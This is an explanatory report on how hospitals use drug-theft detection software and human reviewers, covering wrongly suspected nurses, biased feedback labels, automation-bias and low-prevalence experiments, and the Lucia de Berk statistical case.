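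Judging honesty from body language has the same weakness as a polygraph examination, because a frightened innocent person can look like a liar in both. Nix warns interviewers against assuming guilt or innocence, since people bend the evidence to fit their assumptions. Yet he also says the conversation must centre on confirming what the data suggest. He advises planning for an admission, an emphatic denial "despite the data", a violent reaction, a resignation or a failure to turn up, but does not list a convincing innocent explanation.

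A drug test provides evidence that doesn't depend on the log. ASHP says hospitals should permit testing for cause and make sure the results are reliable. A positive result is strong evidence of drug use, unless the person has a prescription, but weaker evidence of where the drug came from. A negative result doesn't rule out theft, because the person may be stealing the drug to sell it or may have last used it too long ago for the test to detect.

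Bluesight's *What does ASHP's revised drug diversion guidelines mean for your hospital*, a summary of the 2022 guidelines, states that staff should understand what happens during an investigation, which would at least let nurses learn the procedure before they are investigated.

### Suspension and reports to the authorities

ASHP advises hospitals to remove a person's access to controlled drugs as soon as they suspect theft, and to restore it only after the investigation is resolved. The hospital also decides whether to suspend, transfer or dismiss the person. A modest probability of guilt is enough to justify cutting off access, because doing so protects patients at once and the hospital can reverse it. But many nurses hand out opioids as part of their job, and a hospital with no other work for them will send them home. Software-prompted investigations at Bluesight's customers took an average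 of 63 days, so an unpaid suspension could cost an innocent nurse two months' wages. Paying suspects during the investigation would remove most of that harm.

Reports to the authorities are harder to take back. According to Dillon, hospitals must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) of any theft or significant loss within one business day. A hospital can report a loss of drugs on the DEA's Form 106 without identifying a thief. ASHP advises hospitals to define when they will file the form for a discrepancy they cannot explain.

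A licensing board deals with a named person. When staff steal drugs to feed an addiction, ASHP says hospitals should support their recovery but still refer them to the police and the licensing board, as they would any other thief. Hospitals should also decide in advance when to notify the board about someone who leaves during an investigation, so resigning may not end the matter. The Joint Commission's *Drug diversion and impaired health care workers* lists the Food and Drug Administration's criminal investigators among the additional people to call if somebody may have tampered with drugs.

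### Erlanger, where the software missed a thief

At Erlanger Baroness in Chattanooga, this sequence was almost reversed. Around June 30, 2025, colleagues in the surgery centre reported that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed, according to a Tennessee Board of Nursing order described in a KFF Health News article that CBS News carried. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. He later told state investigators that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June.

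Only then did Erlanger audit four months of his transactions. It found about five instances in which its monitoring software, Sentri7, had failed to flag missing drugs. It also found inconsistencies between what he took out and what he recorded as discarded, which the board said the software should have flagged.

The board wrote in its order that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital, but gave no details. Kristy Drollinger, a Wolters Kluwer executive who spoke about the product in general, said it has no such phase because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. Both statements could be true if the board meant the period when the hospital was still setting up the software. Nobody has explained the discrepancy. Wolters Kluwer would not discuss Erlanger, the hospital drafted a statement but never released it, and two state agencies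 told reporters they had no other documents on the failure.

Outside experts disagreed about the cause. Terri Vidals, founder of a drug-theft consultancy, called catching this kind of theft "the most basics of basics" for the software and wondered whether the users had made a mistake. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, couldn't see how the software had missed the theft either, but said such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently.

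Even one theft a week from mid-March would come to about 15 by the end of June, and the nurse admitted to more than that. The audit found about five cases of missing drugs and an unstated number of other inconsistencies. Unless there were many of these inconsistencies, many of his thefts left nothing in the records for a program or an auditor to find, which may also explain why they were missed. New thinks theft from leftovers can be difficult or impossible to detect.

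The five variances also look more obvious in hindsight than they would have in April. In Bluesight's data, about 6 percent of transactions at US hospitals have a variance, so a clinician with 100 transactions will have about six, most of them paperwork errors. Software sensitive enough to flag a clinician for five variances in four months might flag much of the department.

Whatever the cause, a reviewer who worked only from Sentri7's alerts could not have caught this nurse. His colleagues could, because they observed him directly. Smith similarly said that hospitals that rely only on the software will miss things.

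### Warnings that nobody acted on

A hospital can also ignore the warning, as managers at Adventist Health Bakersfield, in California, reportedly did with their software's alerts in 2024. There is a fuller account of a similar case at a hospital in Medford, Oregon, run by the health system Asante, where the warnings came from people.

*Before Asante deaths and drug diversion went public* (The Lund Report, 2026) describes a federal investigation which found that co-workers reported and documented a nurse's suspicious behaviour for more than a year from May 2022, and that some recorded it on video. The nurse may have replaced patients' fentanyl with tap water, allegedly causing infections linked to a dozen or more deaths. Hospital leaders took 18 months to connect the nurse's behaviour with a surge in blood infections.

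The Asante case shows that managers can overlook a patient's or colleague's report for a year, even though such reports are stronger evidence than a software flag. Among Bluesight's customers, investigations that began with such a report confirmed theft six times as often as those that began with a flag. Managers can more easily overlook a software score that has rarely led to a confirmed theft. The alerts they dismiss will usually be false, so dismissing them seems reasonable until they miss a real theft.

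But hospitals also come under pressure when they fail to prevent drug theft. Kaweah Health, a California health system, reported two drug thefts to the state. In one, the person taking the drugs died of an overdose. Inspectors then found a pattern of negligence by the system's board, managers and care providers, and it faced losing its federal Medicare and Medicaid funding, according to *Management failures put California system's Medicare contract in jeopardy, investigation finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Smith told KFF Health News that hospitals buy the software because a disastrous case could bring a multimillion-dollar fine from the DEA.

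False accusations also harm hospitals. BD's *Five Ways to Address Hospital Drug Diversion* concedes that false positives "waste resources and sap morale". But suspending an innocent nurse doesn't prompt an inspection of the hospital, so the nurse has to bring a case herself.

### Nurses who contest the evidence

In *Demastus v. University Health System*, which the law firm BakerHostetler has summarised, a medical centre confronted a Tennessee nurse with suspicious transactions from its medication-monitoring systems. She denied stealing but could not explain the entries, saying, "I'm not an IT person. I'm a nurse." The hospital dismissed her. She sued under the state's disability law, arguing that it had fired her because it believed she was a drug addict, but she lost.

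The Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of her claim because the law does not count current illegal drug use or addiction as a disability, and because she had not shown that the hospital's stated reason, theft, was a pretext for discrimination. The court did not have to decide whether she had stolen anything, so a hospital that sincerely but wrongly believed its log could have won in the same way.

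Her answer about IT was a poor defence but a reasonable description of her position. A log entry shows that somebody used her account. Dillon's list of weak points at the Mayo Clinic included staff sharing cabinet passwords and colleagues signing as witnesses to the disposal of a drug without watching. Password sharing can put an honest nurse's name on someone else's withdrawal, and a witness who didn't watch can't confirm that she disposed of the drug. To show that either had happened, or that the cabinet had miscounted, she would need camera footage, other users' entries and maintenance records, which the hospital or its supplier holds.

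A Canadian nurse did better before an arbitrator who could examine what her employer had concluded from its own evidence. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario nurse challenges suspension, dismissal for breaches of medication protocols* describes the dispute, which depended on how far drug records reflected what nurses did, though nobody accused her of theft and no software had flagged her. Her employer, the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, had nurses scan each medicine into the patient's electronic record as they gave it. In January 2019 she recorded a dose as given before the patient had returned to the unit. She then asked a colleague to give it, and the colleague gave the patient another patient's medicine. The hospital suspended the first nurse for three days.

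In April, managers found more than 500 medicines, including controlled drugs, in the drawers of a cart she regularly used, along with her belongings. They also found booklets of barcodes not attached to any medicine. A nurse with such a booklet could presumably scan a dose from somewhere else, and the electronic record would look normal.

The hospital interviewed 21 staff members. Nearly all had known of the stockpile for years, and several had used it. The hospital sent the unit's nurses a letter about safe practice but dismissed her. Its grounds were that her belongings were in the cart, that she did not acknowledge her misconduct, and that she had misled managers by denying that she encouraged others to use the stockpile. The arbitrator found no evidence that she had encouraged anyone, and concluded that many others on the unit had been about as involved with the stockpile as she was.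 The hospital had to take her back, with a ten-day suspension in place of the dismissal.

The evidence that saved her job came from the hospital's own interviews. Madeleine Loewenberg, an employment lawyer, thought the hospital had investigated well but reached the wrong conclusions. Software that compared this nurse with her peers might have had the opposite problem, because if a whole unit works around the rules, nobody on it stands out, and a newcomer who follows them may look like the outlier.

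Very few public cases involve a nurse whom this kind of AI software flagged and somebody later cleared, but that does not mean such nurses are rare. Of the software-prompted investigations that Bluesight's customers closed, 19 in 20 ended without a confirmed theft. Those 19 in 20 probably involved thousands of people, almost none of whom appear in any public record.

Hospitals' reports of stolen drugs to the DEA are confidential and need not mention the software or its errors. An investigation that clears a nurse usually produces no report. The nurse has little reason to publicise it and may never learn that a program flagged her. Even proven thefts are hard to trace. Charlie Cichon, who directs an association of diversion investigators, told InvestigateWest's *Oregon patients needed fentanyl but got tap water* that no national database exists and that investigations are often never made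 public. In Oregon, the nursing board had disciplined nurses for stealing drugs at several facilities that had no disciplinary history with the pharmacy board.

Three experts on drug theft told KFF Health News they had never seen a public record of a software failure like the one at Erlanger. That record is an order that exists only because a thief's licence was at stake, and there is no such order when a hospital quietly clears a nurse.

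### Whether investigations correct the software

Even if outsiders can't check the software, the hospitals' own investigators might be able to. Knight and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which users investigate the transactions the model flags as high-risk, judge whether each alert was accurate, and enter their verdicts into the data. The team treats these verdicts as both external validation of the model and new training data.

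Training the model on investigators' findings should work well for some errors. If the software reports a missing dose and the investigator finds it in the chart under another nurse's name, the investigator has verified that the alert was false. With enough such corrections, the model can learn to stop raising similar alerts. Most variances are paperwork problems, so this alone could spare many people an audit.

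Theft is a harder case, because many investigations end with no proof either way. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 staff steal, and the software flags 95 percent of the thieves and 5 percent of everybody else. Investigators prove theft by three-quarters of the thieves they look into, and wrongly mark down 2 percent of the innocent people as thieves, perhaps after disciplining them for careless charting. They record everyone else as a false alarm. The model would then learn from these labels:

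| Who they are | Number | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves, flagged and proven | 71 | Theft |
| Thieves, flagged but not proven | 24 | False alarm |
| Thieves, never flagged | 5 | None, or innocent |
| Innocent, flagged and wrongly marked down | 10 | Theft |
| Innocent, flagged, nothing found | 485 | False alarm |
| Innocent, never flagged | 9,405 | None, or innocent |

About one in eight of the people labelled as thieves is innocent, and 29 of the 100 real thieves are not labelled. Those 29 are unlikely to be a random selection, because they left less evidence or resisted questioning better. A model trained on these labels will therefore get better at finding careless thieves and may learn to miss careful ones. Its measured accuracy could still rise, since the labels used to test it have the same gaps.

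An investigator may also be unwilling to call an alert false. In a set of slides, Dillon advises hospitals, "If you don't find it…you're probably not looking hard enough." If an investigator applied that advice to one nurse, no search could clear her, though it may be sound advice for surveillance across a whole hospital.

A confession confirms a theft without relying on the log. Knight and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic estimate that about 75 percent of investigations into suspected drug theft have closed with a confession. That rate cannot hold for all the investigations that software sets off, because only 5 percent of those at Bluesight's customers end in a confirmed theft.

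The estimate more likely describes cases in which the evidence was already strong, or only those in which the suspect had stolen drugs and so had something to confess. It may also rest on few people. *10 Ways to Halt Drug Diversion by Healthcare Workers* (Clark, 2014) reports that the Mayo Clinic had found drug diversion at least 40 times in five years, and three-quarters of 40 is 30.

When the estimate is applied to 1,000 closed investigations that began with a software flag, about 50 end in confirmation. If three-quarters of those include a confession, about 38 people have confessed, and the hospital has decided against the other 12 on different evidence, such as a drug test or the log itself. The remaining 950 have neither confessed nor been proven guilty. The software's accuracy matters most for these people, and the 75 percent confession rate doesn't show how many of them are innocent.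 Some confessions may also be false, since an exhausted employee who hopes to keep a licence may agree to treatment for a problem she doesn't have.

If the 75 percent estimate is right, an interviewer should treat a denial as substantial evidence of innocence. Suppose three out of four thieves confess when interviewed, and innocent people never do. A thief is then a quarter as likely as an innocent person to deny everything, so a denial divides the odds of guilt by four. If the evidence before the interview put the chance of guilt at 50 percent, a denial should lower it to 20 percent. If the hospital had only a software flag and a 5 percent chance of guilt, a denial should lower it to 1.3 percent. Nix, however, warns interviewers not to back off when they hear a denial.

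Hospitals could make the feedback more useful by recording three verdicts instead of two: theft confirmed by evidence other than the log, an innocent explanation confirmed by such evidence, and unresolved. The software company could then train its model only on the first two. The training data would be considerably smaller and would still omit thieves nobody suspected, but nurses would no longer be labeled innocent because the hospital gave up investigating, or guilty because they charted badly.

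## Experiments on people who review alarms

A reviewer's value depends on the share of true flags they uphold and the share of false flags they clear. The hypothetical theft detector described earlier is correct in 3.5 percent of its flags, so if it flags 1,000 people, 35 of them have stolen drugs and 965 have not.

| Reviewer | Thieves still suspected | Innocent people still suspected | Suspicions that are correct |
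|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 965 | 3.5% |
| Upholds 90% of true flags, clears 90% of false ones | 32 | 97 | 25% |
| Upholds 90% of true flags, clears 30% of false ones | 32 | 676 | 4.5% |

The two reviewers catch the same number of thieves, so a hospital that counted only thieves caught would rate them equally. But an alarm confirmed by the first multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and one confirmed by the second by only 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). Even the first reviewer leaves three innocent people under suspicion for every thief, so the hospital could justify asking further questions but not dismissing anyone.

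### When the reviewer and the detector use the same record

A reviewer who clears 90 percent of innocent people in general won't necessarily clear 90 percent of the innocent people the detector flags, because it picks out those whose records look worst.

Suppose the detector's specificity is 95 percent, so its 965 false flags come from 19,300 innocent staff. A reviewer who read all 19,300 records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of these people would suspect 1,930. If the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, the reviewer would suspect about 97 of the 965 people wrongly flagged, as in the second row of the table. But if both react to the same thing, such as a large number of fentanyl withdrawals, the reviewer could suspect all 965 and clear none of them.

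Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far people and AI models make the same mistakes. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, which included factual questions and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where 0 would mean unrelated mistakes and 1 identical ones. With that correlation, the chance that the detector and the reviewer both suspect the same innocent person is

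0.05 × 0.10 + 0.41 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.032

This is 64 percent of the detector's own error rate of 0.05. The reviewer would therefore clear only 36 percent of the false flags and leave 614 innocent people under suspicion, despite being just as careful as before. The 0.41 comes from very different tasks, so the figure for drug records could be higher or lower. It is probably higher when the reviewer has only the log that the detector scored.

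Face recognition provides a more direct test, because researchers know who is in each photograph. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had rated as very similar. The reviewers did not see the algorithms' scores. They wrongly called a pair the same person in 8.5 percent of answers when an algorithm would match the pair only at a loose setting, and in 21 percent when it would match the pair even at a much stricter setting.

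The strict setting is still safer overall. It lets through roughly a hundredth as many false matches, so reviewers will miss far fewer in total, even though they miss two and a half times the share. But an organisation that tested its reviewers on the easier errors would overestimate how many false matches they catch under the strict setting. The reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, though the team had chosen the ones that the algorithms scored as least similar.

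People and AI also have trouble with some of the same medical images. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing shared errors in hospitals, cites breast-screening research in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested ten mammogram readers on 60 cases. In 14 of them, a commercial AI tool had wrongly flagged a healthy woman. Before seeing the tool's output, the readers cleared only 21 percent of these cases. These 14 cases are a small sample from a set assembled for the test, so the overlap in ordinary screening may be quite different.

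### Missing what is rare

Reviewers also make mistakes, partly because they seldom see a true case. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

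Searchers who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, or require more evidence before they call something a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of their missed targets to drifting attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies showing that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

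In the example, 3.5 percent of flags are true, which is well within the range where this happens. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of the thieves instead of 10 percent, ten or eleven of the 35 would escape instead of three or four. Innocent staff might benefit, since a reviewer who expects to find nothing will clear people readily. The comparison with visual search is loose, though, because a stolen dose may leave no trace in the log, whereas a weapon in a suitcase is visible to anyone who looks in the right place.

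### Following wrong advice

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may also adopt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

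Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The size of the drop is uncertain because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may have been hard to read whatever the AI suggested. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

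A later experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63 percent of those scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable both times.

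By contrast, Chen's mammogram readers cleared 39 percent of the AI's false alarms when they read the cases again six weeks later with its output, up from 21 percent. The low suspicion scores that the AI gave some of these alarms may have reassured them, or seeing the cases a second time may have helped. But where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent, AuntMinnie reports, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less. A hospital manager might likewise pay less attention to a nurse with a low risk score.

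The table applies the rates from these experiments to the 965 innocent people in the example.

| What the reviewers judged | False alarms cleared | Innocent people still suspected, of 965 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, loose setting, algorithm's scores hidden | 91.5% | 82 |
| Faces, strict setting, algorithm's scores hidden | 79% | 203 |
| Brain scans, very experienced readers, AI mark shown | 63% | 354 |
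| Mammograms, AI mark shown | 39% | 589 |
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers, AI mark shown | 23% | 740 |

Some of these reviewers resemble the good reviewer in the first table, and others resemble the poor one. All had an advantage over someone investigating drug theft, because the images usually contained the information needed to answer the question.

### Experiments with recruiters and personnel staff

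Hiring experiments resemble decisions about employees more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, giving them four minutes for each set. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time.

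The four candidates were equally good, so nobody made a worse hire by following the AI on a single set. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily people defer when they have evidence against the AI. But each choice was defensible on its own, so the bias showed only when the choices were added up. The University of Washington (2025) quotes a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

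Professionals deferred much less in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done on a task. Some worked with an AI that considered gender and nationality, others with one that ignored both, and the researchers told them which kind they had.

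Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, little more often than by chance. They were sceptical of the advice in general but followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and the discriminatory AI's advice still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

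In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Investigators of drug theft also lack this feedback whenever a case ends without proof.

Better software may make reviewers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they received higher-quality AI. The researchers who ran it called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

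It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a real workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Unlike a manager who upholds a false flag and may have to dismiss a colleague, a participant who picks the wrong stranger from a list doesn't have to face that person afterwards.

### Alarms that staff learn to distrust

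Reviewers can also err by ignoring alarms, as managers in Bakersfield reportedly did with theft alerts. Many US hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis from Epic, which supplies medical-record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Later evaluations, including an external validation in 2021, found the model substantially less accurate than marketed, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that its second version performs better.

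Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told the magazine that colleagues have trouble trusting alerts from their hospital's central monitoring team. Mitchell estimated that half were false. The hospital requires staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. UC Davis Health tried a wearable sensor for about a year, then dropped it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner on their own.

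These accounts explain why staff lose patience but don't measure how many true alerts staff then ignore. If nurses distrust alerts that are right half the time, an investigator whose theft alerts are right about one time in 29 has much more reason to distrust them.

It may still make sense for the hospital to check every flag. Users told Knight and colleagues how long it takes to check one clinician's records, and 20 minutes is the middle of the range they gave. At that rate, 1,000 flags take 333 hours, which is less than ten hours for each of the 35 thieves, if a check that short can identify them. But the reviewer has to clear 27 or 28 innocent people for each thief, which makes it tempting to skip the next check.

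People can also defer too much to an alert. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was caring for a woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to give her intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not handle the fluid and it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted until a doctor overheard them and ordered a different drug. Hart could correct the alert because he had examined the patient, but he needed someone with more authority to change the treatment.

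### Remedies that researchers have tried

Warning people that a system makes mistakes seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing the system was unreliable. Wilson and colleagues had some success with an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. Participants who took it before choosing candidates were 13 percent more likely to select people who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

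Explanations have a mixed record. Participants in an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues saw how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's score, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Shi and colleagues gave raters three possible answers, each with a short reason. On a set of questions about deception, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports a benefit from explaining the AI's fairness to the people who use it. Fairer treatment of groups would not necessarily help an individual whom the software has wrongly flagged.

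How much an explanation helps someone review a theft flag depends largely on what it contains. "Withdrew more fentanyl than 98 percent of colleagues" only repeats why the score is high, while "No record that the patient received the dose taken out at 2:10 p.m." gives the reviewer something to check with the patient or another nurse.

Having reviewers judge the case before they see the machine's answer looks more promising. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters working alone were right on 36.7 percent of the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 20.6 percent for raters with the three suggested answers. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5 percent alone and 61.7 percent with suggestions) because raters with suggestions did better on items where the AI was right. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the difference on items the AI got wrong. The researchers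 caution that their comparison does not establish that the suggestions caused this difference.

Reviewers who judge a case first may still change their minds once they see the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. If a hospital reviewing an alarm about an employee keeps the reviewer's first judgement on file, someone hearing an appeal can at least see whether the reviewer originally thought the employee innocent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, would require such a record but does not test whether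 keeping one improves decisions.

A further difficulty is that every case in the review queue was flagged by the detector. To hide which cases were flagged, a hospital would have to mix in unflagged ones. Adding 1,000 of them would double the work and lower the share of thieves from 3.5 percent to just under 2 percent, which could lead reviewers to miss more thieves. But the hospital would learn how often its reviewers suspect people the detector did not flag, and might find a thief the detector missed.

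Inserting test cases has the clearest experimental support. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters and added displays that always contained a target, followed by feedback. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In an earlier study by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017).

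When students looked for two letters but the test cases contained only one of them, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. Fabricated theft records would presumably help reviewers notice thefts of the same kind but not thefts by a new method. They might also make reviewers more suspicious of everyone. To protect innocent staff, a hospital could insert flags that it has already proved false, for example with camera footage, and count how many its reviewers uphold, though none of these experiments tried that.

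A second reviewer would be very effective if the two reviewers made unrelated mistakes. Suppose two reviewers of the better kind judge each flag separately, and the hospital proceeds only if both uphold it. About 28 thieves and 10 innocent people would remain flagged, so nearly three suspicions in four would be correct. If the reviewers work from the same record, however, they will share many of their errors. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second human searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't.

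Combining human and AI judgements has improved accuracy little so far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the combination was 0.4 percentage points more accurate than AI alone, partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items. In Shi and colleagues' study, a perfect rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent, but the rules they tested did slightly worse, on average, than always using the more accurate of the two. A second AI would help even less than a person, since the two AI models' errors had a correlation of 0.60.

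A second review matters most where the first reviewer's decision is final. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-assistance payments, in which software flags some cases for review and ordinary checks cover part of the rest. A failed review did more damage than a failure to flag a case, because nobody looked at a flagged case again after its review, while an unflagged case could still get an ordinary check. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are correct, so it provides little evidence about rare misconduct.

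Limits on reviewers' workload are often proposed, but no experiment appears to have tested a cap on cases per hour. The closest evidence comes from Wolfe's group, which forced people to respond more slowly and found that they still missed rare targets. However, those people could only look at the same display for longer, while a theft investigator with more time can phone a colleague or pull the door-badge records. A cap might therefore work better in theft investigations, provided that reviewers use the extra time to get new evidence.

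### Reviewers who teach the detector

Reviewers' verdicts can also improve the detector. *AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that looked for attacks on a large online platform, such as the use of stolen accounts or credit cards. Each day it summarised every user's behaviour in 24 measures and ranked users by how unusual they were. An analyst labelled each case at the top of the list as normal or as a type of attack. A second model learned from those labels, and from then on the original ranking and the second model each supplied half of the analyst's daily list.

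The team tested this on three months of data. The analyst, examining 100 cases a day, would have found 42 of 318 known attacks using the ranking alone and 143, or 3.4 times as many, using the model that learned from feedback. Starting with an extra 28 days of past labels would have raised the number to 211. False alarms also fell. By the last week, the ranking alone wrongly flagged more than 22 percent of legitimate cases to catch 74 percent of attacks, while the combined system caught 87 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of legitimate cases.

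Most of the analyst's work would still have gone into reviewing innocent users. At 100 cases a day for 12 weeks, the analyst would examine 8,400 cases, of which 143, or 1.7 percent, would be attacks, compared with 0.5 percent for the ranking alone. Attacks made up fewer than one in 1,000 events.

The method depends on labels that are mostly right. When a thief uses a stolen credit card, the owner often notices and complains, which confirms the fraud independently of the detector. But Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks went unreported or ended in an inconclusive investigation, and that their data counted these as legitimate activity. The results may not hold for those attacks.

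A drug-theft investigator often has nothing like a cardholder's complaint to check a verdict against, so a detector trained on the investigator's verdicts would also learn the investigator's mistakes. If the hospital treated every upheld flag as a confirmed theft, the reviewer who clears only 30 percent of false flags would label about 707 people as thieves, 676 of them innocent.

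## Nurses suspected because of a cluster of deaths

A nurse can also come under suspicion without any software. A colleague notices that patients seem to die when she is on duty, or a manager compares a list of deaths with the rota, and the apparent pattern serves as the flag. The reviewers are the doctors, toxicologists and statisticians who then examine the deaths. They usually know whom the hospital suspects, so their findings may partly reflect the suspicion they are meant to test.

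### Lucia de Berk

In 2001 a child died suddenly in the care of Lucia de Berk, a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. According to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), the hospital immediately announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then identified other deaths and resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious, and investigators linked her to more at other places she had worked.

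Police asked Henk Elffers, a criminologist trained as a mathematical statistician, to analyse the rotas. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) describes the data he used. On the children's ward, 8 of 1,029 shifts had included an incident, and de Berk had worked all eight. She had worked only one shift on a ward at the Red Cross Hospital, and one of that ward's five incidents happened during it. On another ward there, she had worked a sixth of the shifts, and about a third of the 14 incidents happened during them. Elffers calculated the probability of each ward's result occurring by chance, then multiplied the three probabilities to get 1 in 342 million.

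A court convicted de Berk in 2003, and after an appeal in 2004 she was serving life for seven murders and three attempted murders. The appeal judges wrote that statistical calculations played no part in their verdict. Gill and colleagues doubt this, because the rest of the judgment suggests that the judges and many of the medical experts already believed her presence at so many incidents could not be chance. Her presence also led them to call an incident inexplicable, and therefore suspicious. Toxicological evidence about one death then persuaded the court that she had caused the others, even where there was no sign of how she had done it.

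### What was wrong with 1 in 342 million

The figure of one in 342 million is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work. Many people would take it to be the probability that de Berk was innocent. But the probability of a result given chance can differ from the probability of chance given the result, just as most dogs have four legs but most four-legged animals are not dogs.

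Multiplying the three p-values was also a mistake. A nurse with an average record at each of ten hospitals, and a p-value of 0.5 at each, would have a product of 1 in 1,024, so she would look more suspicious every time she changed jobs. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, allows for the number of tests. If 1 in 342 million is the product of three p-values, the method gives a combined p-value of about 1 in 1.6 million.

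That is still a tiny probability, but it relies on the same list of incidents and the same assumption that only chance makes one nurse's shifts differ from another's. De Berk's shifts probably differed for reasons other than chance. She had rapidly gained qualifications that allowed her to take on harder tasks, and at about the same time, managers began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. Green and colleagues add that a conscientious nurse checks patients more often, arrives early and leaves late, so more deaths come to light while she is there.

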